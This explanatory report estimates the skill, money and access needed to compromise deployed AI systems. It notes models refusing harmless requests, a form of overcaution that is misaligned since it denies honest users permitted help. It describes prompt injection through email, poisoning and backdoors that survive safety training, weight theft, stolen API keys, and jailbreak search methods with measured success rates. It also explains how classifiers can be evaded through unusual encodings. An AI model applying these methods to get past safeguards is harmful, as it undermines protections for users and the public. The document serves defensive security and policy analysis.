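# What It Takes to Compromise a Deployed AI System: Skill, Money and Access

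## What counts as compromising an AI system, and what must an attacker spend?

A deployed AI system is an AI model in use, together with its safeguards, tools, data sources, accounts and servers. Examples include chatbots, coding assistants and email assistants. Each is built around a large language model, which takes in text (and often images and sound) and produces text in reply. Attackers can target the model or anything attached to it, and the skill, money and access they need vary enormously from one part to another. Some attacks take a team of specialists months of work, while others require only a password that somebody left in a public file.

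An attacker compromises an AI system by achieving any of the four aims set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. The aims are to stop other people from using the system (availability), to make it serve the attacker's ends instead of its owner's (integrity), to get information that it holds or that went into its training (privacy), and to get around the owner's limits on its use (misuse). Misuse differs from the other three in that the attacker need not break in anywhere and can be a paying customer with a valid account.

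Mistakes a model makes with no attacker involved, such as making things up or deleting the wrong messages, don't count as compromise. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, follows the common convention of calling such failures safety problems and reserving "security" for malicious input, but admits that the distinction isn't always clear. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, so honest users learn to try again with a better story, for instance that they will lose their job without the answer, which is roughly what an attacker does.

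### A company assistant and its parts

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads their email, searches the company's documents and drafts replies. The company rents a commercial model and sends requests to it through an AI gateway, a server that passes an organisation's requests to several AI providers and stores the keys for them. A key is a long secret string that a provider uses to identify a customer and bill their account.

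An agent is a model that acts through tools. Suppose an employee asks one whether a supplier's latest invoice matches the contract. In the pattern Rescorla describes for any model with tools, ordinary software around the model, called the agent wrapper, sends it the question and a list of available tools. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so it produces specially formatted text that names the email search tool. The wrapper recognises that text, runs the search and returns the results to the model without notifying the employee. A document search follows in the same way, and the process continues until the model has enough to answer.

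That one question has passed through a good many places where an attacker might stand:

- the chat window, and behind it the commercial model with its safeguards
- the mailbox, into which anyone who knows the address can put text
- the document store, which many employees and perhaps some contractors can edit
- the gateway and its keys
- the servers, and the software packages that the company's engineers downloaded to build all this
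- the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which sit with the provider and which the company never sees

Outsiders can't open the assistant's chat window, but they could still attack it through email, because it reads mail from strangers all day. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* (2026) warns that internal systems, like public chatbots, are open to attack.

### The routes in

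Public catalogues list many ways to attack AI systems. *ATLAS* (2026), maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, groups attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, from reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) to impact. It is still growing fast. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) counts more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single phase of work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American policy research organisation RAND, lists 38 methods for just one goal, stealing a model's weights. Most of the catalogued attacks follow one of six broad routes.

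A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Refusals come partly from the model's training and partly from safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. An attacker may have to get past both to obtain the forbidden output, such as malicious code. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests to the same model, which makes it far more valuable than one that works for a single request.

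Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads, which it then follows as if its user had given them. The weakness behind it is basic. A language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, so text that ought to count only as data can work as a command. In the running example an outsider emails an employee, the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the assistant sends other messages from the mailbox to the outsider. The attacker has never logged in to anything, and has gained the use of whatever permissions the employee gave the assistant. (Terms vary here. Many writers, *AI Insights* among them, also speak of "prompt injection" when the person typing is the attacker.)

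Poisoning is placing material in a system's training data, document store or memory to change its later behaviour. A false page in the company's document store could affect every answer that draws on it, long after the attacker has gone. Poisoned training data can also plant a backdoor, a word or phrase that triggers behaviour the model otherwise never shows. Developers gather much of their training data from the open web. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy lapsed web addresses that appear on a published list of training sources and change the content there.

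An attacker can also copy or steal the model itself. Copying usually means distillation, which is training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. The copier gets a working imitation and, as MITRE's *Extract AI Model* notes, stops paying the provider for each query. Theft means taking the weights, which let the thief run and alter the model. RAND found that, beyond the weights, a thief needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture to abuse it free of restrictions and monitoring. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. In the running example, both attacks target the provider rather than the company, which has no weights.

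Attackers who get hold of a stolen key or find an unprotected server can use someone else's paid or private model, which is called LLMjacking. The victim pays while the attackers use the model themselves or resell access to it. A gateway is an especially valuable target because it holds keys to several providers. An attacker who only wants to do harm can run up charges until the victim can no longer afford the system. *AI Insights* lists this as "denial of wallet".

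The sixth route is tampered software. The attacker alters a package, a plug-in or a downloadable model and lets the victim install it. Malicious code then runs with the system's own permissions and can often reach the keys and the documents. A tampered model is harder to clean than a tampered package because backdoors can survive both further training by the new owner and extra safety training, according to research cited by Vassilev and colleagues.

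### What attackers spend

Every route uses some mixture of five resources, including skill, time and money. Skill covers several specialties, since a person who can take over a server may know nothing about training models. Time includes the hours people work and the calendar time during which a weakness must stay open. Attackers spend money on queries to the model, computing and accounts, and they may need many accounts when a provider keeps closing them.

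The fourth resource is access, meaning whatever the attacker can already reach before the attack begins. The fifth, often overlooked, is the ability to go unnoticed. Distilling a model, for example, takes a great many queries, and providers look for that pattern. Rescorla reports Anthropic's allegation that Chinese AI laboratories distilling its models hid their queries by routing them through proxy networks and mixing them with innocent ones. Such disguise costs money and slows the work down. An attacker who has no need to hide, or who can test where nobody is watching, avoids that expense and delay.

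Access comes in levels. In rough order of how much control they give, they are:

1. Public chat. The attacker types into a window that anyone can open and reads the replies. Even this indirect contact may reveal details of the model behind a product, according to MITRE's *AI-Enabled Product or Service*.
2. The programming interface. The attacker sends requests from software, thousands at a time if the budget allows, and can sometimes change settings or see how probable the model found each word.
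3. Fine-tuning. Some providers let customers train a model further on their own examples. An attacker can use such a service to strip out refusals.
4. Content the system reads. The attacker can write to an email, web page or document that the system will take in.
5. Credentials. With a valid password or key, the attacker looks like a legitimate user.
6. Servers. The attacker controls a machine that runs the wrapper, the gateway or the model.
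7. The weights. The attacker has a full copy and can do anything with it.

The levels are not ordered by difficulty. For the company's assistant, anyone with an email account can reach the fourth level, while the third may require a contract and a credit card. An attacker can also skip levels. NIST's taxonomy has rough equivalents for most of them (query access, resource control, training data control and model control), but it concentrates on attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, so it covers stolen passwords only briefly.

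### Who the attackers are

Defenders also need a way to describe attackers. RAND consulted security experts to define five categories of attacker capacity, which have become a useful standard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reuses them unchanged. Each category describes an operation rather than a type of person, so a skilled group working through a list of random targets can fall into a low category.

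| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure and no access, or (for the insider) significant access |
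| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

These categories, which RAND calls thresholds along a continuum, should be used with care. RAND designed them for the theft of weights and left most prompt injection and poisoning out of its analysis. It also defined them partly by the number of people involved. Rescorla considers current AI models very effective at finding and exploiting software flaws, so one person with a good model may now belong in a higher category than the headcount suggests.

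### Why access can replace skill

The third row of the table pairs a disgruntled employee with ten professional criminals who have a million dollars. RAND put them together because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The employee may have no hacking skill at all, but does have access.

Much of an attacker's skill goes into getting from the access they have to the access they want. An attacker in a public chat window who wants forbidden output must get past the model's training and its classifiers. With the weights, the attacker can run the model without the classifiers and train the refusals away, which Rescorla calls relatively straightforward with current models. For models whose weights are public, others have already done this and posted the results. In the running example, a thief with the gateway's keys can use the company's account without a clever prompt.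 Access can also substitute for stealth. MITRE observes that valid credentials make an attacker harder to detect, and its *Full AI Model Access* says that preparing and testing attacks offline, which a full copy of the model allows, is hard to detect.

Expert estimates show the same pattern. RAND asked specialists how likely one operation in each category of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company, where success meant getting materially closer to the weights. They gave an amateur a 40 to 60 percent chance by exploiting exposed credentials and at most a 20 percent chance by distillation. They gave a crime syndicate a 60 to 80 percent chance by bribery and a 20 to 40 percent chance by distillation. These are judgments from 2024, not counts of real attacks, and RAND marked distillation as a method that could change very rapidly.

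Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted a second group of experts about the theft of research know-how. These experts rated attacks through exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and compromised software packages as feasible even for amateurs. The explanation given is that such attacks succeed mainly through the defender's human and process failures. Two years earlier, RAND's experts had given amateurs little chance of compromising software packages. The two groups were judging different targets, so the difference in their ratings is weak evidence of a trend.

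An attacker still has to find the key, bribe the employee or get hired. But the money and effort this takes depend heavily on how careless the defender has been, and the attacker's talent may hardly matter.

### Paying once and paying every time

An attacker spends time and money on developing an attack once, and then on each use of it. A universal jailbreak might take a skilled person weeks to find but only a few seconds to paste. Tricking employees into giving up their passwords takes little development but new effort for each victim.

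The distinction matters because people often quote a single price. RAND's example is an estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way of running code through the Chrome browser. A state that already has a stock of such tools spends much less on one more operation. Small attackers can have the same advantage when someone else, such as a researcher who published a working method, has paid the fixed cost.

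Attackers can spread the fixed cost of developing an attack over unusually many AI systems, because so many run on the same few models. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* describes how an attacker can look for a jailbreak through the ordinary programming interface and then use it against other applications that run on the same model. The company's assistant may therefore be compromised by an attack that wasn't developed with the company in mind. Sharing a model also helps defenders, because the provider can block the jailbreak for all of its customers at once, and attackers then have to pay the fixed cost of developing another.

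## How is the cost of an attack measured?

People who test AI systems report the cost of an attack in at least six different units, and there is no fixed way to convert between them. The same attack can have a high measured cost in one unit and almost none in another.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-hours | Skilled people's time up to a first success | The experts' past experience, computing, the cost of using the attack again |
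| Dollars | Whatever the tester paid for | Whatever the tester got free, such as published methods |
| Number of queries | Requests to the model | The price of a query, work done away from the model, the risk of detection |
| Success within *k* attempts | Share of attacks that work in a fixed number of tries | The price of a try, and what happens after try *k* |
| Computing operations | Arithmetic that the attack requires | People, accounts, the risk of detection |
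| Bounty prices | What a buyer offers for a working attack | What the finder spent |

The UK's AI Security Institute uses expert-hours, which are probably closest to what most people mean by difficulty but depend heavily on the expert. Someone who has already broken ten models can reuse tricks on the eleventh, so their hours understate what a newcomer would need. Dollars are easier to compare with an attacker's budget. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports breaking two of four leading models for under $300 each. But dollar figures from different testers may not be comparable, since one may count only the bill for queries and another may add wages.

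A bounty is a reward for a working attack, and its size shows what the attack is worth to the buyer. If somebody collects a $10,000 bounty within a day, the attack was probably cheap to find. If nobody collects it for a year, the attack may cost more than $10,000, nobody capable may have tried, or somebody may have found an attack and sold it elsewhere.

Researchers usually measure the difficulty of an attack by its success rate. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the chance of breaking a model in one attempt. In November 2026, its attacks seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 percent chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are good for ranking models, but they leave out the work of inventing the attacks, which Gray Swan draws from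 public competitions. They also cover only a single attempt, and a real attacker can try more than once.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and assume attempts are independent, so a failure doesn't change the probability that the next one succeeds. The probability that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. On average, it takes 1/*p* attempts to get the first success.

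In a hypothetical example, an attack works 1 percent of the time and each query costs $0.05. The attacker has about a 50 percent chance of success within 69 attempts, which cost $3.45, because the chance that all 69 fail is 0.99^69, or about one half. A successful attack takes 100 attempts on average, or $5, which is higher because unlucky runs can be long. An attacker who wants a 95 percent chance of success must budget for 299 attempts, or about $15.

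Now suppose that each attempt also has a 10 percent chance of losing the attacker's account, and that accounts cost $10 each. Over an average of 100 attempts, the attacker loses about ten accounts, which adds $100 to the $5 for queries. The initial account adds another $10, so the expected cost of a success is about $115. Because most of this cost comes from accounts, halving the provider's charge for queries would save the attacker only $2.50, while catching offenders twice as often would add roughly $100.

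The cost of an attack also includes development. If an attack costs *F* to develop and *c* per use, and the attacker uses it *n* times, the total cost per use is *F*/*n* + *c*. A jailbreak that costs $20,000 to develop and 10 cents per use (again, invented figures) works out at $20,000.10 for one use, $20.10 per use over a thousand uses and 30 cents per use over a hundred thousand. The marginal cost *c* has to include failures, so for the attack in the earlier example it is more than $100 rather than five cents.

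Expert-hours mostly measure *F*, the fixed cost of developing an attack, while query counts and success rates mostly measure *c*, the cost of each use. Two accurate reports on the same jailbreak can therefore give costs that differ by a factor of thousands.

### Why the average misleads

The formulas for repeated attempts assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose that half of all forbidden requests succeed 2 percent of the time and the other half never do. A test that tries each request once would show the same average success rate as if every request had a 1 percent chance. But after 69 attempts, an attacker with a randomly chosen request has a 38 percent chance of success, not the 50 percent the formulas give, and further attempts can't raise it above 50 percent. The formulas can also underestimate an attacker's chances, because an attacker who learns from each refusal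 has better odds on the fiftieth try than on the first.

Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, provide data on how much the effort needed for a jailbreak varies between requests. They ran an automated search for jailbreaks against 40 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They tried the same 100 harmful requests on each model, with no limit on the number of rounds. The search eventually succeeded on every request with every model, so only the effort required could be compared.

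The average across models was 13.68 rounds, but that describes few of the requests. For 31 of the 40 models the median was in single digits, and a few hard requests pulled up the mean:

| Model | Median rounds | Mean | Hardest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1 | 4.46 | 316 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 2 | 16.90 | 926 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 31 | 64.96 | 402 |

For the Mistral model, one request out of 100 took about 70 percent of all the rounds, and for MiMo-7B-RL, one took more than half. If every round had the same independent chance of success, a mean of 16.9 would imply a median of about 12, and the hardest of 100 requests would typically take about 85 rounds, far fewer than 926.

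The right figure to quote depends on what the attacker wants. The median, if anything, overstates the number of rounds needed by someone who would accept any of a hundred harmful answers, because they can take the easy ones. An attacker who needs one particular answer may need 926 rounds. If testing had stopped at 30 rounds, 30 of the 40 models would still have refused at least one request, and a tester might have wrongly recorded those requests as safe.

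The absolute numbers don't apply to commercial chatbots. A round of the search is not equivalent to a query to a public chatbot, because the search used the models' weights, and the 40-model comparison included no safeguard classifiers. The same grading model helped steer the search and judged whether it had succeeded, which may have inflated the 100 percent success rate, although Xiu and colleagues checked some of the answers by hand.

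### Counting operations instead of queries

The amount of work behind each query also varies. One attack sends a ready-made template, while another runs more than a hundred trial calculations before each new guess. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts arithmetic operations. The idea comes from classical computer security, where a system's "work factor" is the computing effort needed to break it.

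Passing text through a model once (a forward pass) takes about 2*NL* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *L* is the length of the text in tokens (words or fragments of words). The researchers add up all the passes an attack needs through the target, any helper model that rewrites the prompts, and a judge model that checks whether the answer is harmful. Working backwards through the target to find which changes to a prompt would help takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass.

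They then give the attacker a budget of up to ten attempts per request. For each budget, they plot the average number of operations used per request against the share of requests that have succeeded by that point. They summarise the resulting risk-compute curve by the computing needed to reach 50 percent success and by "average efficiency", the risk an attacker gains on average per unit of computing.

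The study covers ten open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters and three kinds of attack. The first uses fixed templates. In the second, a helper model rewrites the prompt after each refusal. The third is a gradient search, which uses the target's weights to improve a string of text added to the request. The researchers ran each attack on each model ten times, with different random seeds, on 200 harmful requests. The models ranked very similarly on a second benchmark of 100 requests. The table shows how much computation some of the attacks needed to reach 50 percent success, in trillions of operations. "Not reached" means that ten attempts weren't enough.

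| Model | Templates | Helper model | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3, after its first stage of fine-tuning | 52.4 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Tulu 3, final version | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 21.2 | 31.3 | Not reached |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

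In the Tulu rows, the model was hardest to break after fine-tuning on example answers. The later training stages, which used people's preferences and automatically checkable tasks, removed some of that protection. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that those stages included few adversarial examples and may have made careful refusals a lower priority.

Extra safety training on Qwen3 increased the computing needed for both attacks that use ordinary language but made the gradient search easier. The suggested reason is that the training used natural-language attacks, and a gradient search finds strings that look nothing like them. The protection also varied by subject. With templates, reaching 50 percent success on the safety-trained model took about five times as much computing for harassment as for cybercrime, so the model's average across subjects would be a poor guide to the computing needed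 for a cybercrime attack.

An attacker without access to the target's weights can run the gradient search on a small open model and try the resulting text on the target. When the researchers did this with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter target, they succeeded on 15 percent of requests. More computing didn't help beyond that point, which a single success rate would not have shown.

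The larger Qwen2.5 model takes 20 times as many operations to break by gradient search as the smaller one, but it also has about 15 times as many parameters, and the operations per pass grow in proportion. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a bigger model rather than from greater resistance to attack. The larger model was still somewhat harder to break, as success within ten attempts fell from 99 to 73 percent. When an attacker queries a hosted model, the provider performs those operations and charges by its own price list.

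None of these attacks costs much. A gradient search over all 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or at most three minutes per request. The differences between attacks and models are more informative than the totals, but those differences may not hold for the largest commercial models, which the study didn't test. The study also left out attacks designed to get around a particular defence, which would probably have been more effective.

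### An older method: attack potential

Counting operations or queries leaves out the attacker's skill and access. Evaluators of conventional products faced the same problem long ago and chose to score several resources together. Their method is part of the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. It rates the "attack potential" an attack requires on five factors, which EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* lists as elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment.

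An evaluator gives points for each factor and adds them up. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, summarises the general scale:

- elapsed time, from 1 point for less than a week to 19 for more than six months
- expertise, from 0 for a layman to 8 for several kinds of expert
- knowledge of the target, from 0 for public information to 11 for critical secrets
- window of opportunity, from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access

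Equipment adds further points. The total puts the attack in one of five bands: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High or Beyond High. Ruiz Gualda (2009) explains in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* that developers use the bands to state which attackers a product should withstand, and evaluators test it against an attacker of that strength. Passing at one level does not show that a product would withstand stronger attackers. According to guidance from FMV, the Swedish agency, an evaluation against Basic attackers would not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more.

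An attack on the company assistant that reads its staff's email would score about 1 point if an outsider with no special skill spent a few days sending it messages, using only public information. It would score 48, before counting equipment, if it took experts from several fields, critical secrets, difficult access and more than six months. The scale captures the value of access, which a count of queries misses. However, its weights are a convention, so an attack that scores 20 doesn't necessarily cost twice as much as one that scores 10.

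Smartcard evaluators refined the method. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, issued a new version of their guidance, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices*, in 2025. The 2020 edition, from the Joint Interpretation Library, separates finding an attack from carrying it out, much like *F* and *c*. But it adds the two scores, whereas the formula for cost per use divides *F* by the number of uses. The sum describes the first complete attack, so it overstates the cost of the thousandth use of a jailbreak posted online.

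GlobalPlatform points to related gaps in applying the smartcard approach to connected devices. Attacks that scale to many devices are catastrophic, manufacturers patch the devices regularly, and the method hardly considers attacks made of several parts. All three points also apply to AI systems. Scores also go out of date. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) tells evaluators of combined products to look again at an old, publicly known weakness if new technology has made it significantly easier to exploit, and capable AI models are an obvious candidate for such technology.

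### Grading what the attacker gains

To decide which jailbreak to fix first, a defender needs to know what each one takes to carry out and what it gives the attacker. In mid-2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that combines the two. It covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking, and runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

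Four scores go into the level:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for output at the level of an expert in the field, or output that greatly speeds up such experts.
- Breadth: how many different targets or hacking tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
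- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work scores zero.

The sum sets a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it because the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other findings. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is assigned level 0 without further scoring.

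Only the last two scores measure how much an attack requires of the attacker, and an attack that requires less gets more points. Because these points are added to those for the attacker's gains, a powerful jailbreak that is hard to find and use can get the same total as a modest one that anybody can copy, though the two call for different responses.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, and no other tool could, the jailbreak would get a serious rating. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the rating is 0 because every scanner now detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the cost of the attacker's best alternative was very high in 2021 and is close to nothing now.

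That is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, but the score depends heavily on which baseline the assessor chooses. If the assessor decides that other widely available models could have done the same, the score falls to zero regardless of the other three axes.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in that decision. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak had prompted the US government to impose export controls on the company's models. A low grade for a future jailbreak could therefore be worth a lot of money to Anthropic. According to Quartz (2026), its partners on the scale include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell AI models. Anthropic published the draft for criticism and invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure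 Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report what they find to AI companies, which makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's grades.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system for grading jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The Forum is an association of AI developers, so developers would again be writing the rules for grading failures of their own products.

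## How much work does it take to make a guarded model break its rules?

Expert testers have needed from ten minutes to more than seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for a leading commercial model. The time depends mainly on how much the developer has invested in defences and whether those defences cover the attacker's subject. A beginner would probably need far longer, unless someone has already published a working jailbreak. An attacker who has the model's weights can skip most of the work.

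### The layers an attacker meets

Developers of the best-defended models rely on trained refusals, safeguard classifiers and account monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model family released in July 2026, describes all three.

OpenAI trains its models to decline dangerous requests on their own, using some invented examples and some from real traffic. On a test of severe biology requests with no other safeguard running, the largest model, Sol, avoided an unsafe answer 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 95.8 percent for Sol's predecessor.

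Trained refusals fail because a model has to generalise from its training examples. A request with a new cover story or in an unusual form, such as a code, an image or a half-finished document, may fall outside what those examples covered. Much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses, and the model can't check who is asking.

The classifiers work separately from the model's judgment. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, some read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing. If the activations look dangerous, the system pauses the answer while a second check decides whether to block it. For all three models, a fast classifier picks out messages about biology, chemistry or hacking and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which can block the response. On a test set of deliberately difficult cases, OpenAI's monitors caught 94.8 percent of the biology examples and 80.6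 percent of the hacking examples.

A classifier can block only what it recognises, and it is often a smaller model than the one it guards, so an attacker may be able to use a language or encoding that the main model can process but the classifier can't. Classifiers also cover only the subjects their developers chose. Making them stricter would catch more, but would also block more honest users. OpenAI admits that its hacking safeguards cause friction for such users, and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

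OpenAI monitors accounts for patterns across conversations. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may go to automated review and sometimes to a human, after which OpenAI can restrict or ban them. Enforcement often comes after the attacker has received some answers, and a banned attacker can try to open another account. Monitoring is harder when a business serves thousands of people through one account. OpenAI lets such customers label each end user's traffic so that it can act against one person without restricting the others. It calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" because legitimate security researchers can look much like attackers.

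The layers work better together than their separate failure rates suggest, at least against long tasks. OpenAI argues that serious hacking help takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If a jailbreak worked on 90 percent of exchanges, independently, it would work 50 times in a row only about once in 200 tries. The attacker's real odds are better because they can often repeat a failed exchange, but each failure gives the account monitors something to notice. This is why OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which don't require the attacker to invent a new trick at every step.

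### Ten minutes or seven hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts tried to get each system to help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. They needed 10 minutes to find and apply an attack on the older system that was already public, but over 7 hours to break the newer one, for which they had to invent a new attack.

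The fortyfold increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours is encouraging, but it compares two different kinds of work. The 10 minutes were spent reusing an attack somebody else had already discovered, while most of the 7 hours went into developing a new one, work that only has to be done once.

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and gives two more comparisons:

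| What varied | Harder case | Easier case |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, both for biological misuse | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| Subject, same model | About 5 hours for biological misuse | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests |
| Provider, recent models | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |

Models are better defended on some subjects than on others, which helps explain why public claims about jailbreaks conflict so often. A developer can truthfully report strong defences against biological misuse on the same day that users post offensive output from the same model. The institute found gaps even within a single subject, where some malicious requests got an answer without any jailbreak.

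More capable models aren't necessarily harder to break. In data from a public attack competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, scores on a standard capability test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the large gains to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training against attacks.

The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, no matter how much developers had invested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

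In 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

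The institute then tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI fixed problems along the way. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking, which OpenAI says were "often developed within hours" and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch. The institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

Unlike a criminal, the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it applied, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider sees little more than a refusal and has to guess which layer caused it. The testers would presumably have needed more time without this access, though nobody has published a figure for how much.

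OpenAI's own search used computing on a very different scale. It spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, looking for universal jailbreaks automatically. That is about 80 years on a single processor. OpenAI measured the best jailbreak it found by the share of tasks the jailbroken model could complete on CyberGym, a set of hacking exercises:

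| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so neither attackers nor defenders can assume that a jailbreak will make the model's answers worse. The final zero applies to one attack that OpenAI had already found and studied, so it is little evidence of how the model would handle a new attack, and the human testers' results suggest that new attacks would follow.

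OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which followed later in 2026, refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths. OpenAI credits new training techniques and says the improvement extends to longer tasks. But neither a refusal rate on a developer's own test nor Gray Swan's single-attempt success rate for GPT-6.2 Astra can be converted into hours of expert work.

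Experts can automate some of the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### What a cheap search finds

FAR.AI measured how little an attacker could spend and still succeed. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks. Some contain the harmful request, while others add a persona or a follow-up question, or change the form of the text. Most came from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The team adapted them because providers tend to block exact copies of well-known prompts.

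The blocks fit together in more than 100 million ways. In June and July 2026, the researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced tester had chosen. The harmful requests covered five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive threats, plus hacking. To save money, the team screened the combinations in stages:

1. Each combination faced 8 requests per subject and had to succeed on at least half.
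2. Survivors faced 24 new requests in the subject and again had to succeed on half.
3. Those still left faced the full set of 72, and counted as universal jailbreaks if they succeeded on at least 75 percent.

Automated graders checked whether each answer was relevant, helpful to the attacker and specific enough. On a sample of 600 answers that people also judged, the graders wrongly passed 2.3 percent of the failed attempts and missed 23.6 percent of the real jailbreaks. The jailbreak counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

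| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's combinations worked far more often than random ones, at 77 percent compared with 6 percent for Grok and 46 percent compared with 2 percent for Gemini. The expert had not tuned the attacks to any model or subject. The subjects ranked in nearly the same order by success rate in both searches, which suggests that the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently.

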